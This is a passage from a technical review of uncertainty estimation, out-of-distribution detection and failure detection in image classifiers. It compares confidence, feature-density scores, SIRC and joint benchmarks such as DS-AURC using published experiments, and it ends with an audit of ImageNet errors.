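Confidence reflects two kinds of uncertainty, so it is low both for the desk and for many new objects. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge and, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, can be reduced with more training examples. In the snout example, the 15.9 points of error from overlapping classes are aleatoric, and the extra 2.9 points from the misplaced boundary are epistemic.

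A common way to separate them is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. The comparison uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p.

With two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. If the networks' probabilities are averaged, the entropy of that average splits into two parts:

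H(average p) = average H(p) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information. It is the epistemic part, and it grows as the networks disagree more. The table below applies the formula to two invented cat-or-dog networks.

| Photograph | Probability of "cat" from each network | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
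|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Cat half behind a sofa | 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hairless cat | 99%, 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Airplane | 97%, 97% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same for the cat behind the sofa and the hairless cat, but the split shows that more training data would help only with the hairless cat. The method fails on the airplane because both networks make the same confident mistake, which leaves no disagreement to measure.

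The entropy of a single network can even be misleading. Each network in the table has far lower entropy on the hairless cat than on the cat behind the sofa. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove more generally in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that if two inputs have the same total uncertainty, the one with more epistemic uncertainty must have a lower average entropy. This is because epistemic uncertainty and average entropy add up to the total. At least one network in the group therefore has lower entropy on the input with more epistemic uncertainty.

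### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues built the Dirty-MNIST data set to show what this confusion does in practice. It combines MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with deliberately ambiguous digits. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the ambiguous digits are made with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Blending the codes of two digits can produce a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. The classifier trains on both clear and ambiguous digits, so both are familiar. The OOD inputs are pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

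The entropy of the classifier's softmax probabilities separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. For clothing, entropy ranged from low to high, so no threshold could separate clothing from digits. The density of the network's features separated clothing from digits, but not clear digits from ambiguous ones.

Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use both measures, much as Dubuisson and Masson combined a density threshold with Chow's rule.

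The density check worked with a ResNet-18 that used spectral normalisation, but not with two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16. Those networks mapped clothing and digits to the same region of feature space, as happened with dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Combined with the ResNet's connections that let information bypass layers, it helps keep different inputs apart.

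The benefit was largest in active learning, where a model selects which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When the model selected digits with low feature density, it reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples. When it selected digits with high softmax entropy, accuracy peaked at about 50%, because ambiguous digits used up the labels. The difference was smaller when the pool contained only clear digits. The model then needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy using density and 245 using entropy.

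This helps explain why confidence does well on many OOD benchmarks. Their familiar images have usually been selected to be clear, so an uncertain answer probably indicates an unfamiliar input. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, entropy had an AUROC of 0.944 and density had 0.979. Density still did poorly on harder cases. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a set of objects from other classes, entropy scored 0.507 and density scored 0.594.

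### When familiar data pile up

Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all. A model trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would have almost no uncertainty about its parameters, so the mutual information would fall towards zero for every input, including airplanes, which the model had never seen.

One experiment used a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, with features from a network trained on ImageNet. A normal distribution around the best-fit weights represented the remaining epistemic uncertainty about them. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a classifier with no measure of epistemic uncertainty.

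A linear classifier is a favourable case for their argument because it has few weights. Enough varied familiar data will determine all of them, and therefore its answer for every unfamiliar input. Larger networks could agree on all the familiar data and still disagree about an airplane, but extra capacity does not reliably produce this disagreement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites work showing that epistemic uncertainty can also vanish as networks get larger.

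This objection applies less to the density measure that Mukhoti and colleagues use, because that measure does not depend on disagreement between models. When they trained on larger portions of Dirty-MNIST, feature density rose for familiar inputs while softmax entropy stayed about the same. Training on more data of the familiar kind should therefore make familiar inputs easier to recognise without making images of clothing look familiar too.

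Density still fails when the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. It also ignores how common an input is in the OOD source, which the best rule must take into account. Li and colleagues showed the effect of this omission on ImageNet features by starting with a density model that used the features' measured spread, then gradually making that spread equal in every direction. At each step, the model fitted the familiar photographs worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

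### Tests with known or estimated uncertainty

Researchers also disagree about whether current methods measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. *Position* (2025), which discusses uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which aleatoric and epistemic scores did about equally well at detecting OOD inputs and at predicting disagreement between human annotators. *Position* concludes that the two often cannot be separated, and recommends choosing scores by how well they perform a task, such as deciding when to decline.

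Some correlation is unavoidable, though, because ambiguous inputs can also be hard to learn. On ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found correlations of up to 0.45 between the methods' epistemic scores and the images' true ambiguity. It also found that pairing the Mahalanobis distance with softmax uncertainty gave two reasonably accurate and less correlated scores. This supports the design of Mukhoti and colleagues, which also measures the two kinds of uncertainty at different points in the network.

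To measure how much correlation is excessive, a researcher needs to know the true uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created data for which they could calculate it, taking inputs from 13 real data sets and using known functions with known noise to generate the values to be predicted. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true epistemic uncertainty, defined as the spread of functions compatible with the data, had an average correlation of 0.42. Nearly all of the 17 methods exceeded the true correlation by at most 0.15. The excess was larger when the definition of epistemic uncertainty also included systematic error in the model's predictions. The methods predicted numbers rather than classes, so the results may not carry over to classifiers.

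Even accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty may detect OOD inputs poorly. Wizgall and colleagues trained the same methods on white wines and used their epistemic scores to detect red ones. Several methods had an AUROC of about 0.98, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data. The researchers then compared only red and white wines at similar distances. The two methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best in the main test now scored 0.53 and 0.55, and the highest score for any method was 0.67. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine reached 0.95, so the measurements contained enough information to tell them apart.

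In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, and treated the distribution of those labels as the truth. This let them estimate the regret for each photograph, which is the amount by which the classifier's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. In the snout example, the misplaced boundary misclassifies 62% of animals in the strip between 0 and 0.5 and the best boundary misclassifies 38%, so the regret there is 24 percentage points.

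Researchers ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret and again by how well the scores detected OOD images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for OOD images similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 for very different ones. When they repeated the regret test with newly trained networks, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the first, so chance does not explain the mismatch. On face photographs, the regret and OOD rankings agreed better, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

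Paplhám and colleagues also question whether active learning is a good test of epistemic uncertainty. On seven other image collections, choosing examples by their true regret was usually no better than choosing at random. The digit experiment therefore shows that choosing images by density avoids wasting labels on ambiguous ones, but not that density measures epistemic uncertainty accurately.

Their data could rarely be used to test whether separate scores help, because the photographs with the most aleatoric uncertainty also tended to have the most regret. Uncertainty and regret differed clearly in two collections, one of pigs and one of trees. Even there, the best combination of a method's two scores typically came only 4% (pigs) and 9% (trees) closer to the ideal result than the better score alone.

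*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports more success from training a model directly to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. One part of the model learns to predict its avoidable errors and another learns to predict ambiguity in the labels, with no shared parameters. On five data sets, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two scores without reducing accuracy. Low correlation alone is weak evidence, since Wizgall and colleagues found that the least correlated scores were not necessarily the most accurate. But the ambiguity score also followed disagreement between annotators, while the avoidable-error score responded more to prediction errors and scarce data.

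### The cost of training on outliers

Outlier exposure takes a more direct approach by training the classifier to be uncertain about examples from outside its classes. The training loss becomes

loss = loss on familiar images + α × loss on outliers,

where the target for every outlier is an equal probability for each class and α sets how much the outliers count.

Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using images from a separate collection as outliers and setting α to 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class collections they tested, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

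The training also reduced accuracy by more than 10 points on altered or differently sourced images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These images are examples of covariate shift, like the dark photograph of a cat, so a correct answer was still possible. Lower confidence alone cannot explain the loss, because accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell as well.

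This could make a cat-or-dog classifier used at night worse overall, because the network may reject more airplanes but mislabel more cats. The overall effect depends on how often each kind of input appears and on whether the training outliers resemble the new objects. For example, Li and colleagues trained an "anything else" class on cups and skyscrapers. It detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes, keyboards and porcupines.

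### Mistaking errors for unfamiliar images

Inputs that a classifier gets wrong can also look OOD. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, studied this by training classifiers on data with wrong labels. They used CIFAR photographs labelled by online workers and clothing photographs labelled from shopping websites, with 9% to 40% of the labels wrong. They also made versions with artificial label errors. They trained 396 classifiers and tested 20 OOD detectors on each, using correct labels for the test images.

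Even with 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC for OOD detection fell by more than 5 points. On the clothing photographs, the best result for confidence fell from 0.776 with clean labels to 0.660 with the shopping-site labels. Completely random label errors usually reduced detection performance more than real ones at the same rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors cluster on confusing images, which lets a network learn where to be less confident.

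They then separated the familiar test images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. Confidence was no better than guessing at distinguishing the misclassified images from OOD images, with a median AUROC of about 0.5. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median AUROC of at least 0.6, and all four use information from the network's features.

This helps explain why more accurate classifiers often appear to be better at OOD detection. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

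overall AUROC = a × AUROC for right answers + (1 − a) × AUROC for wrong answers,

where each AUROC compares familiar images with OOD ones. Suppose a detector scores 0.91 on right answers and 0.50 on wrong ones. At 95% accuracy its overall AUROC is 0.89, and at 60% accuracy it is 0.75. The detector is equally unable to tell errors from OOD images in both cases, but the more accurate classifier makes fewer errors to confuse it.

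In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) repeated the comparison with 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by different methods. OOD detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. The newer training methods raised accuracy but also changed the network's features and logits in ways that made familiar and OOD images harder to separate.

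The results for three detectors show a trade-off. The nearest-neighbour detector measures an input's distance to the closest training examples in feature space. GRAM compares patterns of features throughout the network with those from training images.

| Detector | AUROC, right answers vs OOD | AUROC, wrong answers vs OOD | AUROC, right vs wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
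| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM is the best of the three at identifying an image's source because its score hardly depends on whether the classifier's answer is right. For the same reason, a runtime monitor that used GRAM alone would accept misclassified familiar images about as readily as correctly classified ones. Confidence often wrongly flags those errors as OOD images, but a monitor that has to block wrong answers should reject both.

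## Benchmarks: do detectors of unfamiliar inputs catch wrong answers?

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether a classifier's confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones and familiar inputs from OOD ones. Most later researchers worked on only one of these tasks. Jaeger and colleagues describe four separate fields in which researchers try to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and standard methods. A detector could therefore become the best in its field without anyone checking how many wrong answers it missed.

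### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues asked how many wrong answers would get past a perfect OOD detector. A benchmark records which images are OOD, so they simulated this detector by rejecting those images and accepting the rest.

The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each collection was paired with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar test images, and three contained adversarial examples. With two networks per collection, this gave 54 scenarios, 18 for each kind of OOD image.

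In the median new-class scenario, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. It caught a smaller share under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These percentages depend on how many OOD images the test contains. At 93.7% accuracy, the CIFAR-10 network makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images, and a perfect OOD detector accepts all 630 errors. Each image from a new class adds an error, which the detector catches.

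| New-class images added to 10,000 familiar ones | Errors in total | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,630 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,630 | 61% |
| 100 | 730 | 14% |
| 10 | 640 | 2% |

Every row uses the same classifier and detector. If one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, the detector misses 630 of the 730 errors, and no improvement in OOD detection can change that. A less accurate classifier also lowers the share of errors caught in the first row. At 77% accuracy, a perfect detector catches only 81% of errors even when half of all images belong to new classes.

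The same arithmetic shows how many right answers a detector can reject under covariate shift. Suppose a test adds a copy of each of the 10,000 images, brightened by a factor of 3. The network gets 55.2% of these copies right. A perfect OOD detector would catch 88% of the errors but also reject 5,520 right answers.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios on finding OOD images and on finding errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest box that contains the features of a class's training images and rejects anything outside it. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. For the other five detectors, the researchers used whichever threshold gave the best balance of missed cases and false alarms, which a developer could not do without labelled examples of the failures.

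They also found that an easy way to improve a detector is to fit it only to the training images that the classifier gets right. Developers usually fit detectors to all of them. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these had unusual features that stretched the boxes. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%.

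### Why confidence is hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all four fields on six familiar data sets, including biomedical images and pictures from wildlife cameras. They tested each method on ordinary images and on several kinds of shift: unseen subclasses of a known class, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes.

The benchmark used AURC because some methods change the classifier as well as the confidence score. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs a network many times with random parts switched off and averages the answers. ConfidNet instead adds a small network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. On the CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet had the better AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so a user would have seen fewer errors with it. Its AURC was better too,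 at 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073 on CIFAR-100, where lower is better.

No method beat confidence across all the tests. Confidence, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, had the best or nearly the best AURC on every familiar test set and under every covariate shift. Results were mixed under new-class shift. The table compares plain confidence with the Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer, and lower values are better.

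| Familiar data | Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unseen subclasses | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes (house numbers) | 0.456 | 0.470 |
| House numbers | Familiar | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| House numbers | New classes (held-out digits) | 0.147 | 0.124 |
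| Wildlife cameras | Familiar | 0.086 | 0.188 |
| Wildlife cameras | New classes (held-out animals) | 0.267 | 0.360 |

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why confidence catches wrong answers so well on familiar images. Training pushes the softmax output towards the true probability of each class, so confidence should be the best available estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Most OOD detectors rely less on the softmax output and lose some of this information.

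Confidence depends only on the gaps between the class scores, not on their overall size. Their size can help detect new classes if the network gives lower scores to objects it has not learned. The next table shows this with invented scores.

| Photograph | Cat score | Dog score | Confidence | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 6 | 1 | 99.3% | 6 |
| Cat half behind a sofa | 7 | 7 | 50% | 7 |
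| Airplane | 2 | −2 | 98.2% | 2 |

Confidence ranks the cat behind the sofa last and the airplane almost level with the clear cat. The largest score ranks the airplane last, but it puts the cat behind the sofa first even though that answer is as likely to be wrong as right. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, using the largest score instead of confidence often helped with new classes and usually hurt elsewhere.

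Rounding may have made confidence look worse than it is in earlier studies. Computers usually store class scores with 32 bits of precision, which rounds a confidence extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. Many answers then tie, and the score can no longer rank them. Jaeger and colleagues found that, for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding lowered the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.949 to 0.859. The effect is largest for accurate networks because they give so many answers with near-total confidence. Storing the scores with 64 bits almost removes the problem.

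### Counting familiar errors as familiar images

Changing the familiar test images can reverse a ranking of OOD detectors. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, compared confidence with GradNorm, a score computed from the gradient of the network's training loss. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and took OOD images from four other collections. When all the ImageNet validation images counted as familiar, confidence had an FPR@95 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's. When they left out the validation images the network misclassified, confidence was 16.6 points better.

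The reversal follows from the definition of FPR@95. A standard ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet validation images wrong. A threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar images can reject at most 5 of those 24 percentage points, so it must accept at least 79% of the wrong answers. Many wrong answers have low confidence, so a confidence threshold must be set much lower to accept them, and it then accepts more OOD images too. A score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones doesn't need its threshold lowered in this way.

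Xia and Bouganis found the same effect with Energy, a detector that adds up the exponentials of all the class scores and takes the logarithm. They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with OOD images from iNaturalist. Energy beat confidence at OOD detection, but only because it gave misclassified photographs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was no better than confidence at separating OOD photographs from correctly classified ones. A runtime monitor that used Energy would therefore let more errors through than one that used confidence.

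LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, found that the failures of every OOD detector they tested were concentrated on misclassified familiar inputs. Their own detector learns a separate temperature for each input, which lets the network reduce its training loss by becoming less confident where it makes mistakes. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, their detector accepted 31% of OOD images, while a detector based on the network's confidence accepted 83%. They suggest their detector works because OOD inputs resemble familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. If they are right, the same signal helps detect both OOD inputs and classification errors, and a detector that uses it loses points on any benchmark that counts rejecting a misclassified familiar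 input as a false alarm.

Zhu and colleagues proposed counting both kinds of mistake that matter to a user, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. They applied this measure to nine detectors and 45 ImageNet classifiers. Their eight test sets included corrupted photographs and drawings of known classes, as well as four collections of new classes. They set each detector's threshold to accept either 95% or 99% of the training images that the classifier got right.

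No detector consistently beat confidence by a clear margin, and results for some detectors varied widely between networks. ViM, for example, combines class scores with a measure of unusual features. On VGG19, an older convolutional network, it made the wrong decision on 68% of images at the 99% threshold, compared with 32% for confidence. On the transformer Swin-B, it beat confidence by 0.14 points. The ranking also depended on the threshold. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing Energy, was about 2 points worse than confidence on VGG19 at the 99% threshold but slightly better at 95%.

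### The case for keeping OOD detection separate

Benchmarks for OOD detection are still useful because their outlier labels stay valid when a developer retrains or replaces the classifier, whereas failure labels change. Jaeger and colleagues also accept outlier labels for tasks that have no classifier, such as looking for anomalies in unlabelled data.

New classes may also need their own remedy, such as adding a class for airplanes or keeping airplanes from reaching the classifier. If a score is low for every kind of failure, the developer can't use it to decide when to apply that remedy.

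These are good reasons to measure OOD detection, but they do not justify rewarding a detector for accepting wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by removing misclassified familiar images when they test on new classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) does the same and tests detection of familiar errors separately. A developer then gets two results for each score and still has to decide how to build one monitor.

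Xia and Bouganis simplify that decision. A monitor should reject both OOD inputs and misclassified familiar inputs, so it only has to separate correctly classified familiar inputs from everything else.

### Combining two scores with SIRC

The best combined rule adds the chance of error to a multiple of the density ratio, which a developer rarely knows. Xia and Bouganis looked for a practical substitute that would use information about unfamiliar features without disturbing the ranking of familiar inputs. Their method is SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination:

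C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + e^(−b(S₂ − a))).

Here S₁ is confidence, and S₁max is its highest possible value, 1. S₂ is a feature score that tends to be lower for OOD inputs. It can be the total size of the network's features or the negative of the residual, the part of the features outside the directions in which familiar features vary most. The monitor accepts an input when C is above a threshold.

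The first bracket measures doubt, or how far the model's confidence falls short of certainty. The second multiplies this doubt by a factor that grows as the features look less familiar. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar inputs, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. An input with average features then has a factor of 1 + e^(−3), or 1.05. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the average and 8.4 at five.

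The table applies the formula to four of the invented photographs, with invented feature scores.

| Photograph | Confidence | S₂, in standard deviations from average | Factor | Doubt × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 95% | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Hairless cat, labelled "dog" | 91% | −1 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Airplane | 97% | −5 | 8.39 | 0.25 |
| Cat half behind a sofa | 55% | 0 | 1.05 | 0.47 |

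The airplane ranks above the clear cat on confidence alone. SIRC gives the airplane the same score as a photograph with ordinary features and 76% confidence, so a strict threshold rejects it. The cat behind the sofa remains last. The hairless cat is still accepted because the network's confidence is high and the cat's features look nearly normal.

Multiplying also limits the feature score's effect. If the network is 99.99% confident, the doubt is 0.0001, and S₂ must be almost ten standard deviations below average to raise the product to 0.1. At exactly 100% confidence, the doubt is zero, so the feature score has no effect.

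Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet classes and an error rate of 19%, using nine collections of OOD images. The table shows what else each score accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the right answers.

| Score | Wrong familiar answers accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| GradNorm | 88% | 44% |
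| Residual alone | 96% | 79% |
| SIRC (confidence and residual) | 52% | 35% |

SIRC matches Energy on OOD images without accepting more wrong answers than confidence does. The residual alone is useless for finding errors on familiar inputs, so the improvement depends on the formula ignoring it for ordinary inputs. The formula also limits the harm from a misleading residual. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual was worse than guessing, but adding it to confidence raised the share of accepted frames only from 26.5% to 27.3%. ViM, which adds a residual to Energy, accepted 45% of those frames, while Energy alone accepted 14%.

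Even 52% is a high share of errors to accept. Results for OOD images also varied widely between collections, which the average doesn't show. Adding the residual cut the share of noise images accepted from 57% to 11%, but the share stayed at 60% for objects that resemble the 200 known classes.

### Two scores with separate thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the two scores. They evaluate the system with DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring. Both measures count an accepted OOD input as an error, and the OOD images in the experiments all come from new classes.

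DS-F1 balances two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all familiar inputs that receive a right answer. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2 × right answers accepted / (inputs accepted + familiar inputs).

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Of the ten photographs that illustrated the basic measures, this example omits the two dark ones, which belong to known classes, and keeps the six familiar photographs, the airplane and the fox. The best threshold on confidence alone is 0.80, which accepts six photographs with four right answers, so F1 is 8/12, or 0.67. If a feature score rejects only the airplane, the monitor accepts five photographs and F1 rises to 8/11, or 0.73.

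A perfect monitor would accept only the four right answers and score 0.80, because the classifier's two errors on familiar photographs still reduce recall. For a classifier with 77% accuracy, the highest possible score is 0.87.

DS-AURC summarizes error rates across the whole range of thresholds. For each share of familiar inputs accepted, it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest error rate, then averages those rates over all shares.

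Adding a second score cannot make either measure worse. A developer can always set its threshold low enough to accept every input, so that only the original score has an effect. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than its direction. The table shows the DS-AURC that Li and colleagues obtained by pairing confidence with each of three detectors. Values are comparable only within a column, because the columns use different test images.

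| Score paired with confidence | CIFAR-100, similar new classes | CIFAR-100, very different images | ImageNet, similar new classes | ImageNet, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| GRAM | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.097 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

The best pairing in the table lowers DS-AURC by 15% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for ImageNet on very different images, but by only 3% and 6% on similar new classes. Pairing with GRAM works best for the CIFAR-100 network on very different images but barely helps the ImageNet network.

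These results assume that the developer knows the best thresholds, which requires labelled OOD images of the right kind. Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 images as OOD data and then tested the system on handwritten digits.

| Scores used | F1 with thresholds chosen beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the digits |
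|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| ReAct | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

Using two scores was still better than using one, by 0.011. But choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD image made the combined system worse by 0.059, more than five times the gain from the extra score.

### Improving the classifier instead

Researchers can also use the joint measures to compare training methods. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and a second with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD, but it made errors on familiar inputs harder to detect. The ordinarily trained network scored better on both joint measures.

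Li and colleagues then assembled a training recipe, SURE+, that improves both kinds of detection. It blends pairs of training images and alters individual pixels. It also favours network weights that still perform well when changed slightly, and it averages the weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

With confidence as the only score, SURE+ lowered DS-AURC on similar new classes from 0.202 to 0.173. With ordinary training, no added detector lowered it below 0.196. On very different images, SURE+ alone reached 0.314, about the same as ordinary training with GRAM, and adding GRAM to SURE+ lowered this to 0.263. Better training therefore helped more than adding a second score for inputs that resemble the known classes.

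Results differed for DINOv3, a large vision transformer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. After ordinary fine-tuning, pairing confidence with ReAct lowered DS-AURC on similar new classes by 13%, from 0.168 to 0.146. SURE+ reached only 0.156 without a second score and 0.145 with ReAct. Two simpler training methods did better with the Mahalanobis distance, at about 0.140. The small gains of older networks on similar classes may thus partly reflect the limits of their features.

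### Which feature score to add

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied how the best score depends on the network. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the same four image collections. They sorted the OOD images into near, middle and far groups using CLIP, a separate model that measures how similar images are in content. Then they ranked the scores in each setting and identified those statistically tied for best.

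| Task | Best scores, convolutional network | Best scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting familiar errors | Confidence and similar scores | Confidence and similar scores |
| Detecting near OOD images | Energy, largest class score, nearest-neighbour guidance | GradNorm, reconstruction error |
| Detecting far OOD images | Nearest-neighbour guidance, distance to the boundary, similarity to typical class features | GradNorm, reconstruction error |

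Reconstruction error measures how poorly a compressed description, learned from familiar features, reproduces the features of a new input. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between the networks to how their features are distributed. The convolutional networks that had many classes packed each class tightly around its centre, so distance from the centres was informative. The transformer kept more of the varied structure from its pretraining, and its class centres summarised its decisions less well.

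The comparison does not show whether the architecture or the pretraining made the difference, because only the transformer was pretrained. The same scores also may not suit another transformer. GradNorm did well here, but when Zhu and colleagues tested it with Swin-B, its rate of wrong decisions was 34 percentage points higher than that of confidence. Their tests used ImageNet and also counted errors on familiar inputs. Confidence remained the best choice for catching errors on familiar inputs with both networks that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested.

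Adding a feature score carelessly can undo that advantage. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and tried to detect its 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The feature score was each image's distance from the centre of its predicted class. A logistic regression fitted to 1,000 other labelled images combined the scores into an estimated probability of error.

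| Score | AUROC, right vs wrong answers | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance quadrupled the number of errors among the most trusted half of the answers. Gogulapati suggests a cause but did not test it. Most confidences are close to 100%, and the difference between 99% and 99.9% is only 0.12 standard deviations. In a weighted sum, ordinary variation in distance can outweigh these small differences in confidence, which help to rank the answers. SIRC avoids this because its factor stays close to 1 for ordinary familiar inputs.

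The experiment used one training run and a simple distance. Because it included no OOD images, it measured the harm from using the distance but not any benefit it might have had. The experiment also showed how a worse ranking affects a developer with little labelled data. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted answers were wrong, if future images came from the same source.

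| Labelled images for setting the threshold | Answers accepted using entropy | Answers accepted using all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 71% | none |
| 500 | 81% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 81% |

With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the three-part score met the guarantee, so the system had to decline every input.

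## Audits: what errors on familiar inputs look like

A benchmark counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the recorded label, so every test of failure detection depends on those labels. A count of errors also doesn't show why the classifier made them. Several research groups have instead examined the errors one at a time.

### 676 apparent mistakes on ImageNet

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every mistake that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters made on 20,000 ImageNet validation images. Many of these photographs show more than one object, and earlier reviewers had recorded the additional valid labels. The transformer's answer matched one of the valid labels 96.3% of the time, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

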